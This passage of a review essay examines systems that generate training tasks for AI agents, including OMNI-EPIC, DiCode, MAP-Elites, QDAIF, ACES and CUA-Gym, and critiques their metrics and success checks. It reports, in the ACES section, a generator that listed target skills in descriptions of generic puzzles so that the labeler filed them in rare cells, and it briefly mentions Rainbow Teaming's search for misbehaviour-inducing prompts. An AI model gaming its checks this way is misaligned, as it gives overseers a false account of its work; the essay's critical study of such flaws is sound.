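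Some clusters consist of variations on one idea. In the cluster around task 90, the robot fetches something and brings it back. Task 90 takes place outdoors, task 24 in connected rooms, and task 27 on two levels joined by a ramp. Task 102 has several objects to fetch, and the time limits vary between tasks. Faldor and colleagues argue that such variations could make agents more robust. Of the four levels of variety described earlier, these tasks differ in theme and partly in structure, but they require much the same main skill.

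Counting every task as solved also hides tasks that the robot can't do. According to the published prompt, the robot cannot grab, lift, carry or stack objects, and the model must not propose tasks that require this. Yet in task 90 the robot must lift or carry a heavy ball, and in the restaurant task it must stack dishes. In a normal run, agents would probably fail such tasks, and the failures would steer the generator away from them, but this run recorded no failures.

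The code can also require less than the description. The description of the construction task, number 76, says the robot must pick up bricks, metal and planks and put them in bins. But the program counts an object as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once it touches the right bin, so pushing would be enough. This brings the task closer to the robot's abilities but makes it more like the many other pushing tasks in the archive.

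### Coverage with and without the archive

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions, again without training. One had no archive, and the other had an archive but no model of interestingness, so its prompt did not call for interesting tasks and GPT-4o did not screen the results.

OMNI-EPIC measured coverage by reducing the embeddings of all the tasks to two dimensions and dividing the result into a grid. With 50 bins along each axis, the grid has 2,500 cells, so 200 tasks can fill at most 8% of them. The full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version. It also filled more cells on grids with 10, 20, 30 and 40 bins per axis, so the result does not depend on one choice of cell size.

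The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-value, below 0.05, suggests. Each method had three runs. The strongest possible result, in which all three runs of the full system beat all three runs of a reduced version, would occur by chance one time in 20. The paper used the Mann–Whitney U test, and an exact version of that test therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with one value per run. The reported p-value must come from an approximation or from several values per run.

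The version without an archive was also a weak baseline. The standard settings use a temperature of 0, at which a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If this version used them, its prompt changed little between calls and it was almost certain to repeat itself. The comparison shows that the archive helps under these settings, but this version might do better at a higher temperature or with a varied prompt.

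The version without a model of interestingness tests the judge more fairly, because it still had an archive. Its result suggests that the judge, or the request for interesting tasks, widens the range of tasks. Faldor and colleagues removed both together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. As described earlier, coverage of a text map is also a poor measure of how varied the skills are.

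### Five shorter runs with training

Faldor and colleagues also did five shorter runs with training to test whether agents could learn the tasks. In the run they describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected 1 as uninteresting.

One rejection in 23 could mean that the generator rarely repeated itself, or that the judge was lenient. Leniency is likely because the judge's prompt counts a task as interesting if it meets any one of five conditions: novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, useful, or not too easy. A near-copy of a stored task could pass because it is fun to watch.

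In tasks 5 and 6, the robot kicks a ball into a goal that slides from side to side. The two tasks have the same dimensions, rewards and success check, and differ mainly in when an attempt ends. Task 6 may be a revision of task 5, since the system can revise a task after a failure. Task 6 also introduces an error by ending the attempt if the ball enters one half of the field, even though the goal extends into that half.

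In these runs, the full system again tended to fill more cells than the reduced versions, but not all of the differences were statistically significant. Faldor and colleagues attribute this to the length of the runs and expect the advantage to grow over time. The full system showed a clear advantage in variety only in the runs where no agent trained.

### Whether success means success

The number of learned tasks depends on success checks that a language model wrote. Faldor and colleagues showed 50 people videos of the robot with descriptions of its tasks. The participants' judgements of whether the robot had succeeded matched the automatic checks 72.7% of the time.

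This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the checks reported success. In the run described above, they reported success on 16 of the 22 tasks agents trained on, also 72.7%. If the videos showed each of those tasks once, a person who answered "success" every time would have matched the checks equally often. A breakdown by successes and failures would show whether the checks did better than that.

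Some checks in the published code are too strict, and others are too easy. According to its description, task 4 is complete when the robot reaches the far platform, which is 3 metres wide. The agent passed even though the code requires the robot to come within 25 centimetres of the platform's centre. The requirement is this strict because the code uses half the platform's thickness where half its width would make sense.

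In task 25, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump onto the wall. The code counts any contact with the wall as success, so a robot could succeed by driving around the box and bumping into the wall. Such an error also reduces variety, because a task that seems to require planning and climbing becomes another task about driving to a place.

Faldor and colleagues tried judging success from snapshots with models that can interpret images, but found the models too inaccurate at the time. Newer models may do better.

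### ANNECS and the claim of no stagnation

Faldor and colleagues measured progress with ANNECS-OMNI, which extends a metric that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020. The original metric, ANNECS, is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when the system creates it, and if an agent eventually solves it. ANNECS-OMNI also requires a language model to classify the task as interesting compared with the tasks already solved.

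The full system scored significantly higher on ANNECS-OMNI than both reduced versions, with five runs of each. Its score rose throughout the runs, and Faldor and colleagues conclude that the system produced new and interesting tasks "without stagnation" for as long as they could run it. They call this a new high point for the field.

The score is a running total of solved tasks that the judge accepts, so it can never fall. A slower rise would be a better sign of stagnation, and there is some evidence of one, since the share of attempted tasks that agents learned fell as the runs went on. Faldor and colleagues interpret this as a sign that tasks became harder, which fits the widening gap between their agents and agents trained from scratch. More frequent code errors could also have contributed.

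The third condition had no effect on the full system's score. ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI were identical, which means the judge rated every solved task interesting. This is unsurprising because a language model had screened the tasks for interest before training. The 0% collapse result in Dynamic Context Evolution was circular in the same way.

The runs were also too short to test whether variety lasts. Even without an archive, few of Lingo and Chhajer's late packaging ideas repeated early ones. A run of about 25 tasks, or even 200, could easily end before the generator had used up its common ideas.

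Faldor and colleagues say the generator could get stuck alternating between types of task that the judge keeps rejecting as too similar to stored ones. They consider this unlikely because task generation is random and the possible environments are diverse. But at a temperature of 0, most of the randomness comes from which stored task the program picks. The system discards rejected tasks, so if the program picks the same stored task again before the archive changes, the generator receives almost the same prompt and will probably make the same proposal. Listing rejected tasks in the prompt might prevent this.

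### Darwin completeness

The longer-term goal of OMNI-EPIC is *Darwin completeness*, Clune's 2019 term for the potential to generate any possible learning environment. Earlier systems of this kind varied a few preset features, such as the size and type of obstacles. OMNI-EPIC writes environments in Python, which is Turing complete, so it can in principle express any computation, including any environment that a computer can simulate.

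Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that their system is not Darwin complete, mainly because all its environments run in PyBullet. They propose letting the generator install or modify other simulators, or write new ones, and expect this to require more capable models. The experiments also used one robot with six actions, and the prompt rules out mazes and anything involving grasping.

Even a system without these limits might explore very little of what it could express, because the generator would still favour common ideas.

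Faldor and colleagues address the related objection that the generator may be copying environments from its training data. They reply that such environments would still be useful for training, that they searched online and found no matches, and that longer runs could keep producing new ones indefinitely. The online search is some evidence against exact copying, but it can't rule out new combinations of familiar parts. The paper leaves open how well the generator and the judge would work on environments unlike anything people have written about.

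OMNI-EPIC also trains a separate agent for each task, so its results do not show whether training on a varied archive produces an agent that can handle unfamiliar tasks. Faldor and colleagues reply that generalisation was not the focus of the study and suggest training a single agent on all the environments.

### One agent and one target game: Dreaming in Code

Two members of the OMNI-EPIC team have since helped develop DiCode, a system that trains a single agent. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) argue that OMNI-EPIC finds interesting tasks in isolation but does not arrange them into a sequence that builds toward a goal. DiCode writes practice levels for one target game, Craftax, in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools, fights monsters and descends through dungeon floors.

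DiCode keeps every level in an archive that records which level each new one came from. A level can be the parent of the next one if the agent solves it at least half the time and solves its existing offspring, if any, less than a quarter of the time. This directs new levels to where the agent has got stuck. The program chooses among these candidates in proportion to learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. A level with a success rate of 60% has a weight of 0.24 and one with 90% has 0.09, so the program chooses the first more than twice as often.

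The language model, Qwen3-235B, receives the parent level's description and the agent's results on both the parent and the full game. It describes a new level and then writes the code for it. It can place resources and monsters, give the agent tools at the start, or change rules such as how much damage monsters do. In one case, after the agent had become good at a level with ready-made workstations and plentiful resources, the model removed this help and extended the goal.

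Because Craftax also rewards simple actions like eating, agents at first have a reason to ignore a level's goal. A level they have hardly tried then looks too hard, and the generator gets misleading feedback. Mitsides and colleagues therefore add a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average score in the full game.

They trained agents for 2 billion steps and tested them on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds. With DiCode, the average total reward per game was 48.55. The best comparison method, ordinary training on Craftax with no special levels, scored 41.59. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15% for the best comparison method. They also defeated gnome warriors in 15% of games and gnome archers in 11%, while agents trained with the comparison methods never defeated either.

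Further experiments changed one part of the system at a time. The full system's score averages eight runs, and the others average five.

| Version of DiCode | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller generator (Qwen, 80 billion parameters) | 45.88 |
| Smaller generator (Qwen, 30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but cannot change the world | 42.82 |
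| Prompt without parent level or agent's results | 41.12 |

The last row is the most relevant to whether an archive helps. Its generator saw neither a stored level nor the agent's results and did no better than ordinary training, so writing new levels in code was not enough by itself. But this version removed both kinds of information at once, so the gain from including them could come mainly from either one. Choosing parents at random lowered results by only about two points on average, but success against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%. Careful selection from the archive seems to matter mainly for the hardest skills.

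Mitsides and colleagues also report that agents solved the practice levels about half the time throughout training, which they interpret as a sign that the levels kept pace with the agent. The design partly explains this success rate, because the program prefers to replay levels with high learnability, which peaks when the agent succeeds half the time. The researchers note that this preference has a weakness, since a level decided by luck can stay near 50% forever and take up practice time even though the agent learns nothing from it.

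The main results measure the agent's performance in Craftax, not the variety of the levels, so they do not show whether DiCode's range of levels keeps widening. That range is narrower than OMNI-EPIC's by design, because every goal combines the game's existing achievements, and the model can adjust the game's rules but cannot invent new mechanics. Mitsides and colleagues have published the archives of five runs, with each level's description, code and results, so other researchers could measure the variety themselves.

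### Archives of parts

Another drawback of writing every environment from scratch is that fixing one does not improve the others. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds environments for software agents out of reusable parts, which it divides into intents, rules, data and servers. When an environment fails to give reliable feedback, for example because an application lacks a tool that the task requires, the system repairs the faulty part, and every environment that uses that part can benefit.

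The 5,465 environments cover 223 applications. One round of repairs raised the share that were solvable from 71.6% to 88.3%. Fine-tuning on the environments raised Qwen3.6-27B's score on AutomationBench, a test for agents, from 16.0% to 32.0%. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 37.6% to 40.3%.

These figures show that the environments are useful for training, but the number of environments is a poor measure of their variety. Many of them may require the same routine, as with AgentMercury's office tasks. An archive of parts can produce very many combinations from a limited set of ideas, so its range depends on how often the system adds new kinds of parts.

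Checking that each environment matches its description also remains difficult. In *PlayTrain* (2026), a language model writes JavaScript games for training agents, and a script checks that each game runs and produces proper observations. Play-testing can still reveal that a game differs from its intended design, as the code differed from the description in OMNI-EPIC's wall task.

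## Filling a grid of task types: MAP-Elites, QDAIF and ACES

OMNI-EPIC and DiCode let the generator decide which type of task to write next. In quality-diversity search, a researcher usually defines the types beforehand as cells in a grid, so an empty cell shows which type is missing.

Mouret and Clune introduced MAP-Elites, a widely used quality-diversity method, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). They described their first results as preliminary. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page from the French computing laboratory LORIA, lists projects that have used the method, including Google's AlphaEvolve, which looks for new mathematical results, and Meta's Llama 3.

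### The MAP-Elites algorithm

MAP-Elites needs two measurements of every item. The descriptor determines the item's cell, and the *fitness* is a number for how good the item is, such as a quality rating or a measured difficulty. Each cell keeps only the fittest item found for it so far, called its *elite* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018, *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*).

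The program works as follows:

1. It places a few starting items in their cells.
2. It picks a stored item at random as the parent.
3. It alters the parent to make a new item.
4. It computes the new item's descriptor and fitness.
5. If the cell for that descriptor is empty, it stores the new item there. If the cell has an elite with lower fitness, the new item replaces it. Otherwise, the program discards the new item.
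6. It returns to step 2 and continues until it has used up its budget.

*DéjàQ* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to practice questions for a language model, with learnability as the fitness f. An alteration q turns a parent question x into a new question x′ = q(x), which replaces the elite y already in its cell if f(x′) > f(y).

A new item competes only with the elite of its own cell. A mediocre balancing task stays in the archive until the search finds a better balancing task, even if every pushing task there is better. Novelty search, by contrast, keeps a task for being unlike the others, whatever its quality.

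The usual summary of a run is the *QD-score*, the sum of the elites' fitness over all filled cells. It rises when the program fills an empty cell or improves an elite, and it never falls.

### An example with nine cells

Suppose the descriptor has two features, topic (pushing, climbing or balancing) and difficulty (easy, medium or hard), and the fitness is a quality rating from 1 to 10. The archive starts with two tasks. "Push a crate through a doorway" is easy and rated 6. "Climb a ladder to the roof" is medium and rated 7. Coverage is 2 of 9 cells, and the QD-score is 13.

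**Insertion.** The program picks the crate task and changes it to "push a crate up a ramp and through a doorway", a pushing task of medium difficulty with a rating of 5. Its cell is empty, so the program stores the task despite its low rating. The QD-score rises to 18.

The program picks the ladder task and alters it to "push a fallen ladder upright against a wall". Like the ramp task, this is a pushing task of medium difficulty. Its rating of 8 is higher, so it replaces the ramp task, and the QD-score rises to 21. A search that only refined pushing tasks would not have used the ladder task as a parent, because it is a climbing task.

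The program picks the crate task again and produces "shove a box through a gate", an easy pushing task with a rating of 6. The current elite for easy pushing tasks is also rated 6, and a new task must score higher to replace it, so the program discards the new one.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | Push a crate through a doorway (6) | Push a fallen ladder upright against a wall (8) | |
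| Climbing | | Climb a ladder to the roof (7) | |
| Balancing | | | |

The program rejected a near-duplicate without comparing any embeddings. It would also have rejected "steer a wheelbarrow around a pond" if that were an easy pushing task rated 5, even though the archive contains nothing like it. If "shove a box through a gate" had been rated 7, it would have replaced the crate task without adding any variety.

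A QD-score by itself can't distinguish breadth from quality. These three elites total 21, but so would seven tasks rated 3 each, so researchers often report coverage as well.

### The parts a language model can take over

Before language models, researchers had to write code for steps 3 and 4. That is practical for measuring a robot's height or speed, but there is no obvious formula for deciding whether a story is a romance or a task is worth attempting. A language model can alter a parent, assign the result to a cell and grade its quality from instructions in ordinary language.

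Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) used language models for all three steps in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF). They tested the method on opinion pieces, short stories and poems. These are not training tasks, because they have no success check and no agent or model learned from them. The experiments are still useful here because a task generator would use the same three steps.

QDAIF produces variants through a technique called language model crossover. It puts a few existing texts in a prompt that typically begins "Here is a random example of", and the model continues the pattern with a new, similar text. The standard setup used a model with 13 billion parameters. The first prompts used three hand-written examples chosen to differ along the axis of interest, such as a positive, a neutral and a negative opinion.

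QDAIF prompts a second model with a yes-or-no question about whether a text is good or fits the requested topic. The text's fitness comes from how likely the model is to answer "yes" rather than "no". Its cell in the grid comes from a similar question with two possible answers, such as whether an opinion is "positive" or "negative". The text goes at one end of the axis if the model is almost certain to answer "positive", and in the middle if both answers are about equally likely.

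These probabilities do not change evenly as a text changes, so Bradley and colleagues made the cells narrower towards the ends of each axis. They found that these cells matched people's impressions better than cells of equal width did. A researcher who uses a judge's probabilities as an axis therefore also has to choose the cell boundaries.

### QDAIF on opinions and stories

The opinions were about eating vegetables and plant-based food, and Bradley and colleagues sorted them into 20 cells from negative to positive. The stories featured a spy and a politician, and the researchers sorted them by genre (romance to horror), by ending (happy to tragic), or by both at once on a grid of 100 cells. Each method was run five times and produced 2,000 texts per run.

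They compared QDAIF with simpler ways of using the same generator:

- a fixed prompt with the three hand-written examples;
- the same prompt with the examples in random order;
- a growing pool that accepts every new text and supplies examples for later prompts;
- a pool of the 100 texts with the highest quality scores, with no regard to variety.

QDAIF had significantly higher QD-scores than all four in every setting. The pool that accepted everything did worst overall, so reusing past output as examples without removing the bad texts can be worse than not reusing it at all. Selecting for quality alone did not significantly beat the fixed prompts.

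Bradley and colleagues also tested the ROUGE-L filter from *Self-Instruct*. It covered more cells than several other methods but had low QD-scores because many of its texts were poor. Adding a minimum quality score improved its results significantly. A version of novelty search that measured distance along the judge's axes did better than most methods that had no diversity goal. With a quality minimum, it came within QDAIF's range on the 100-cell story grid, though its results varied more between runs.

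These comparisons favour QDAIF in one respect, because the same judge guided its search and computed the scores, while the four simpler methods did not target those axes. A higher score shows that QDAIF is good at satisfying the judge, but it doesn't show whether readers would find its texts better or more varied.

### Ratings by people

To find out, six people read texts without knowing which method had produced them, and two people read each text. They rated its quality from 1 to 5 and put it in one of three categories, such as romance, horror or neither. The raters were members of the research team and selected colleagues. The human QD-score in the table is the sum of the quality ratings over the categories that a rater found in a set of texts.

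| Method | Human QD-score | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 |
| Examples in random order | 0.696 | 3.50 |
| Pool of all texts | 0.606 | 3.30 |
| Pool of the highest-scoring texts | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 |

By this measure, QDAIF was practically tied with the fixed prompt, whose texts were rated higher in quality. Each row is based on only 15 texts, five from each of three settings, so the small differences mean little. The study was also poorly suited to showing QDAIF's wider coverage. Bradley and colleagues picked five texts from cells spread across each axis and used the nearest available text when a cell was empty, so a method could leave many cells empty and still supply a varied set of five.

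Human raters largely agreed with the judge's categories. The judge's category matched an individual rater's 73% of the time, as often as two raters' categories matched each other. When both raters chose the same category, the judge's matched it 82% of the time, and 95% of the time when that category was not neutral.

Human ratings rose with the judge's quality scores over most of the range, but the relation disappeared between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some texts had phrasings that the judge scored highly but human readers did not. MAP-Elites makes this problem worse because each cell keeps its highest-scoring text, so an overrated text is hard to replace.

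Automatic scores and human ratings also diverged when Bradley and colleagues replaced the hand-written starting examples with texts the model wrote by itself. The automatic QD-scores were comparable, but the human QD-score fell from 0.772 to 0.383 and the average quality rating fell from 3.9 to 2.2.

Using embeddings as the judge worked even worse. In that version, fitness was a text's similarity to a sentence such as "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The search found texts that closely resembled the sentence, but with hand-written starting examples and the standard way of producing variants, their quality rating averaged 1.7, compared with 3.2 when a language model was the judge.

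### Poems, and naming the cell in the prompt

For poems, Bradley and colleagues used GPT-4 for every step. The grid had five genres, including haiku, sonnet and limerick, and five tones, such as happy and dark. GPT-4 labelled each poem with the closest genre and tone and rated its quality from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD-score was 250. It produced each variant by selecting a different genre and tone and rewriting a stored poem to match.

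After generating 200 poems, QDAIF had a QD-score of 130 (confidence interval 118 to 145). Rewriting the same starting poem each time scored 99 (72 to 117), and requesting 200 unrelated poems scored 76 (67 to 85). If the typical elite had a rating of 8 or 9, these scores would mean that about 15, 12 and 9 of the 25 cells were filled. Even QDAIF left some cells empty, including ones for limericks.

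Bradley and colleagues then had the program choose a genre and tone at random and name them in the rewriting request. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 system that searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, likewise rewrites parent prompts to fit a chosen cell. Specifying the target removes the main weakness of undirected variation, where the generator keeps producing the same genres.

But simply asking for a high-quality poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone, with no archive or parent, achieved a QD-score similar to that of guided rewriting. With an older version of GPT-4, guided rewriting did better. So for a capable model and a small grid of familiar types, naming the cell may provide most of the benefit. A parent is still useful if the developer wants new texts to develop earlier ideas, as the rewritten poems did with the starting poem's imagery.

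### ACES: puzzles with chosen skills

In *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) apply the approach to real tasks with ACES, a system that writes Python puzzles. The results here come from the 2024 revision, which used Llama 3 70B to write, solve, describe and label the puzzles.

Each puzzle is a short test program f, and a solution is a program g for which f(g()) returns True. For example, one puzzle requires a string with 1,000 copies of the letter "o", no two adjacent. Repeating "ho" 1,000 times solves it. ACES can check whether a solution is correct by running the code, so it doesn't need a judge for that.

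The descriptor is the set of skills a puzzle requires, from a list of 20 that includes recursion, hashing and graph theory. This gives 21,700 cells, which matches the number of ways to choose up to five of the skills. The fitness is the puzzle's difficulty for Llama 3 70B, measured over 50 attempts:

fitness = 100 × (1 − share of attempts that succeed)

A puzzle has a fitness of 50 if 25 attempts succeed and 98 if only one does. If no attempt succeeds, ACES discards the puzzle because it may be impossible.

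ACES picks a target cell and steers the generator towards it:

1. It draws one of the 21,700 skill combinations at random, with equal chances.
2. It finds the three closest cells that contain puzzles and takes one puzzle from each, strongly favouring the harder ones.
3. It shows the generator these puzzles with their skills and difficulty scores, and requests five harder puzzles that need exactly the target skills.
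4. Llama 3 70B attempts each new puzzle 50 times.
5. For each puzzle that it solves at least once, the model writes a description and then labels the skills.
6. ACES stores the puzzle in the cell for those labels, whether or not that was the target.

Unlike standard MAP-Elites, ACES keeps several puzzles per cell, and they compete when it selects examples. By the study's formula for step 2, the hardest puzzle in a cell is about 150 times as likely to appear in the prompt as the easiest.

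Pourcel and colleagues ran each method three times, starting from 155 human-written puzzles and making 6,400 attempts to write new ones in each run. They compared ACES with three alternatives. The first always used human-written puzzles as examples. The second altered a stored puzzle without aiming for any cell, as ordinary MAP-Elites does. The third did the same but divided the puzzles into 10,000 cells by their embeddings instead of their skills. They also tested a variant of ACES that altered one stored puzzle to try to fit the target cell.

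ACES and its variant filled up to 700 cells, far more than the alternatives. Their puzzles were also further apart on average according to two embedding models, even though ACES had not used embeddings to guide its search. Undirected alteration used the same skill labels but filled fewer cells, so much of the gain probably came from aiming for a cell. The result for poems suggests that naming the target skills without showing stored puzzles might have done well, but Pourcel and colleagues did not test this.

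Seven hundred cells is only 3% of the grid, but that percentage makes the coverage look worse than it was. Combinations of four or five skills make up 94% of the cells, while the labeler generally gave a puzzle two or three skills, for which there are only 1,330 combinations. Most of the targets ACES drew were therefore combinations its labeler rarely assigned, and a grid limited to combinations of at most three skills would have guided the generator better.

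The puzzles were hard for other models too. Eleven models solved an average of 60% of the problems in HumanEval+, a standard programming test, but only 19% of the puzzles from the ACES variant. Pourcel and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is an incomplete measure of quality, because a puzzle can be hard for a bad reason, such as a confusing test. Measuring difficulty also takes a lot of computation. Fifty attempts at each of 6,400 puzzles would come to 320,000 solutions per run, and a run took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

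### Who chooses the axes

QDAIF uses axes that the researchers chose by hand. For ACES, GPT-4 wrote a long list of programming skills, and Pourcel and colleagues checked it against textbooks and two programming-practice websites before settling on 20. The labeler could choose only from these 20, which avoids the very large number of labels that Lingo and Chhajer got when the generator invented its own. But a fixed list leaves out any skill that nobody thought to include.

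Dividing puzzles by embedding requires no list of skills, but the embedding model then determines which differences count, and its criteria are harder to inspect than a list. This method produced more variety than undirected alteration with skill labels when variety was measured by the same embedding model. The gain did not carry over well to a second embedding model or to the number of skill combinations.

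Adding axes captures more differences, but the grid soon becomes too large to fill. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) point out in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm* that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of axes. With three values per axis, two axes give 9 cells and ten give 59,049. They instead divide the space into a fixed number of regions, however many axes it has. Pourcel and colleagues used this method for the alternative that divided puzzles by their embeddings.

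A language model can also propose the axes. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, had GPT-4o propose them before the search began. Their grids contain robot motions rather than tasks. Each grid collects different ways for a simulated arm to do the same thing, such as grasp a mug.

GPT-4o received a description of the task and the available measurements. It proposed four moments at which to take a measurement, such as the first contact with the mug, and four quantities to measure, such as the position of the gripper. Pairing each moment with each quantity gave 16 descriptors, and the program kept a separate grid for each. It entered every motion in all 16 grids and kept a motion if it was the best in its cell in any of them. GPT-4o also proposed three fitness formulas, and the program kept the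 one that produced the most successes in a short trial.

Garrabé and colleagues compared this with a single descriptor from GPT-4o and with one written by an expert. They scored every method by how many cells of the expert's grid it filled with successful motions. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Task | Expert's descriptor | One descriptor from GPT-4o | 16 descriptors from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
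| Grasp a mug | 5.8 | 140.5 | 375.5 |
| Open a drawer | 113.2 | 97.0 | 334.4 |
| Turn on a tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Slide a mug | 109.8 | 137.6 | 140.6 |

In two of the four tasks, a search using a single descriptor proposed by GPT-4o covered more of the expert's grid than a search using the expert's own descriptor. With the set of 16 proposals, this happened in three tasks. For grasping, the expert sorted motions by where the gripper first touched the mug. Most early motions miss the mug, so the expert's grid held few motions to build on. GPT-4o's grids could also store motions by where the gripper started, so the search had motions to build on from the beginning. Garrabé and colleagues expect the expert's descriptor to overtake GPT-4o's in coverage of the expert's grid if the search runs longer than the 50 generations they allowed.

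GPT-4o's published list of 16 descriptors for the grasping task includes the expert's descriptor, the gripper's position at first contact. The other 15 helped fill the expert's axis. Part of the gain may also come from the fitness formula, which differed between the methods. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 180.5 for the 16 descriptors on grasping.

A task generator could use several grids in the same way. One grid could sort game levels by theme and another by the position of the goal, and the generator would keep any level that was the best of its kind in either grid. This would take less computation than filling one grid with every combination. But testing a task can require training an agent, which takes much longer than testing a motion in a fast simulator.

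### Quotas instead of competition: CUA-Gym

A grid can also be used to plan how many tasks of each type to write. For *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 32,112 tasks for agents that operate software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The tasks take place in 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation websites. MAP-Elites would keep one task per cell, which is too few for training at this scale.

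The grid in CUA-Gym has five axes: platform (desktop, web or both), occupational domain (ten categories), difficulty (three levels), scenario (commercial, educational, scientific or personal), and whether the task involves one application or several. Together they make 720 cells, with about 45 tasks per cell on average. The program counts the tasks in each cell and samples underfilled cells more often. It also works through a tree of each application's features. The tree for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc has 147 end points, such as conditional formatting.

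Generation takes three passes. The first covers every feature. The second adds tasks to cells that still have few, favoring hard tasks and tasks that involve several applications. The third targets unusual cases, such as dragging objects or combining applications in an unexpected order.

Since cells hold many tasks, a grid alone would not prevent repetition within a cell. CUA-Gym therefore applies three duplicate checks to each instruction:

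- Its embedding must have a similarity below 0.85 to every earlier instruction.
- It must share no more than half of its four-word sequences with any earlier instruction.
- No sentence template, such as "Apply X formatting to column Y", may appear more than three times per application.

When an instruction fails, the generator has to rewrite it with more variety. The limit on templates addresses a weakness of the other two checks, since "apply bold formatting to column B" and "apply currency formatting to column F" could pass both even though they are the same exercise.

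CUA-Gym replaces competition on quality with pass/fail tests. One agent builds the software's starting state and an example of the finished state. Another writes the reward program without seeing the first agent's code, and the program must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished state. Language models then vote on each task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts it to check that it is solvable. Without competition, better tasks never replace acceptable ones, but the collection keeps varied tasks that a grid would discard for ranking second in their cell.

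The finished set met the quotas for its main categories. Hard tasks made up 45% (the minimum was 40%), and tasks with several applications made up 38% (the minimum was 35%). These figures are weak evidence of variety, because they show only that the program followed its plan. The plan also called for at least 1,000 tasks per application, but the set can't have met that quota for every application, because 32,112 tasks in 110 environments average only 292 per environment.

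Training on the tasks improved agents. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score rose from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop skills, and from 40.8% to 44.5% on WebArena, whose websites were not in the training set. Wang and colleagues ran each of their largest experiments only once and did not test a version without the quotas or the duplicate checks.

Wang and colleagues tested the number of environments separately, by training models on successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Spreading 3,000 attempts over 80 environments instead of 10 gave a modest improvement. Doubling the attempts to 6,000 across the same 80 environments gave a much larger one. They conclude that more data cannot replace more environments, but showing this would require training on 6,000 attempts from 10 environments, which they did not do.

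### Full grids with little variety

A full grid shows variety only along its own axes. The hundred video-game levels described earlier would fill a grid of themes even though their goals are all in the same place. MAP-Elites could even make the levels more alike in other respects. If levels with the goal on the right have slightly higher fitness, MAP-Elites will keep them in every cell and discard the others.

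Vassiliades and Mouret similarly argue that high-performing solutions in evolutionary search have much in common, so the elites probably lie close together in the space of possible designs even when their behaviour varies widely. In task generation, the equivalent would be a hundred programs with the same structure but different labels.

When Bradley and colleagues sorted their stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. A reader would care about that interaction, but neither this narrow axis nor the quality question rewarded it.

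Labeling errors also put tasks in the wrong cells. Pourcel and colleagues labeled 60 puzzles by hand to check the model's labels. Of the skills the model assigned, 71% were correct, and it found 75% of the skills the puzzles required. A puzzle lands in the right cell only if the model finds every required skill and adds no others. If errors were independent, the model would find both skills in 56% of two-skill puzzles and all three in 42% of three-skill puzzles. Any wrong labels it added would further reduce the share of puzzles in the right cell.

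Even rare labeling errors can inflate coverage. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 puzzles that belong to 100 cells, and the labeler puts 5% of them in random cells of a grid with 21,700. Nearly all of these 50 puzzles land in cells of their own, so the archive appears to cover 150 cells, a third of them falsely. Correctly labeled puzzles add much less to the count because they mostly share cells. A false entry also has no competitor in its cell until the generator writes a real puzzle of that type.

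ACES had a worse version of this problem in early trials. The generator was given the target skills and wrote each puzzle together with its description. It produced simple, generic puzzles and listed the target skills in their descriptions, although the puzzles could be solved without those skills. The labeler relied on the descriptions and put the puzzles in rare cells. ACES then often used these puzzles as examples, which spread the misleading descriptions further. Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by having the model describe each finished puzzle in a separate call that did not mention the target skills.

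A puzzle written as code can still be easier than its description suggests. A sample puzzle in the appendix of the ACES study appears to involve perfect squares and divisibility. The program finds the first perfect square in the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and checks whether the answer is divisible by it. That square is 1, so any whole number solves the puzzle. A labeler could reasonably tag the puzzle with number theory, and it would then fill a number-theory cell even though solving it requires no number theory.

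The difficulty score helps somewhat, because such a puzzle would score close to 0 and rarely be chosen as an example over harder ones, but its cell would still count as filled. The accuracy figures from 60 puzzles don't show how common this is, because errors are probably concentrated in cells with only one puzzle. Checking a sample of those cells by hand would give a better estimate of how much of the coverage is real.

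## Learnable tasks, and whether variety helps the trained model

ACES scored its puzzles by how often one fixed model failed them. A system that generates training tasks needs a score that changes as the learner improves, because a task that suits the learner now may be too easy after more practice. DiCode chooses parent levels using such a score, called learnability, which is p(1 − p), where p is the learner's current chance of success. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and is 0 for tasks the learner always or never solves. Learnability needs only the current success rate, whereas learning progress compares success rates at different times.

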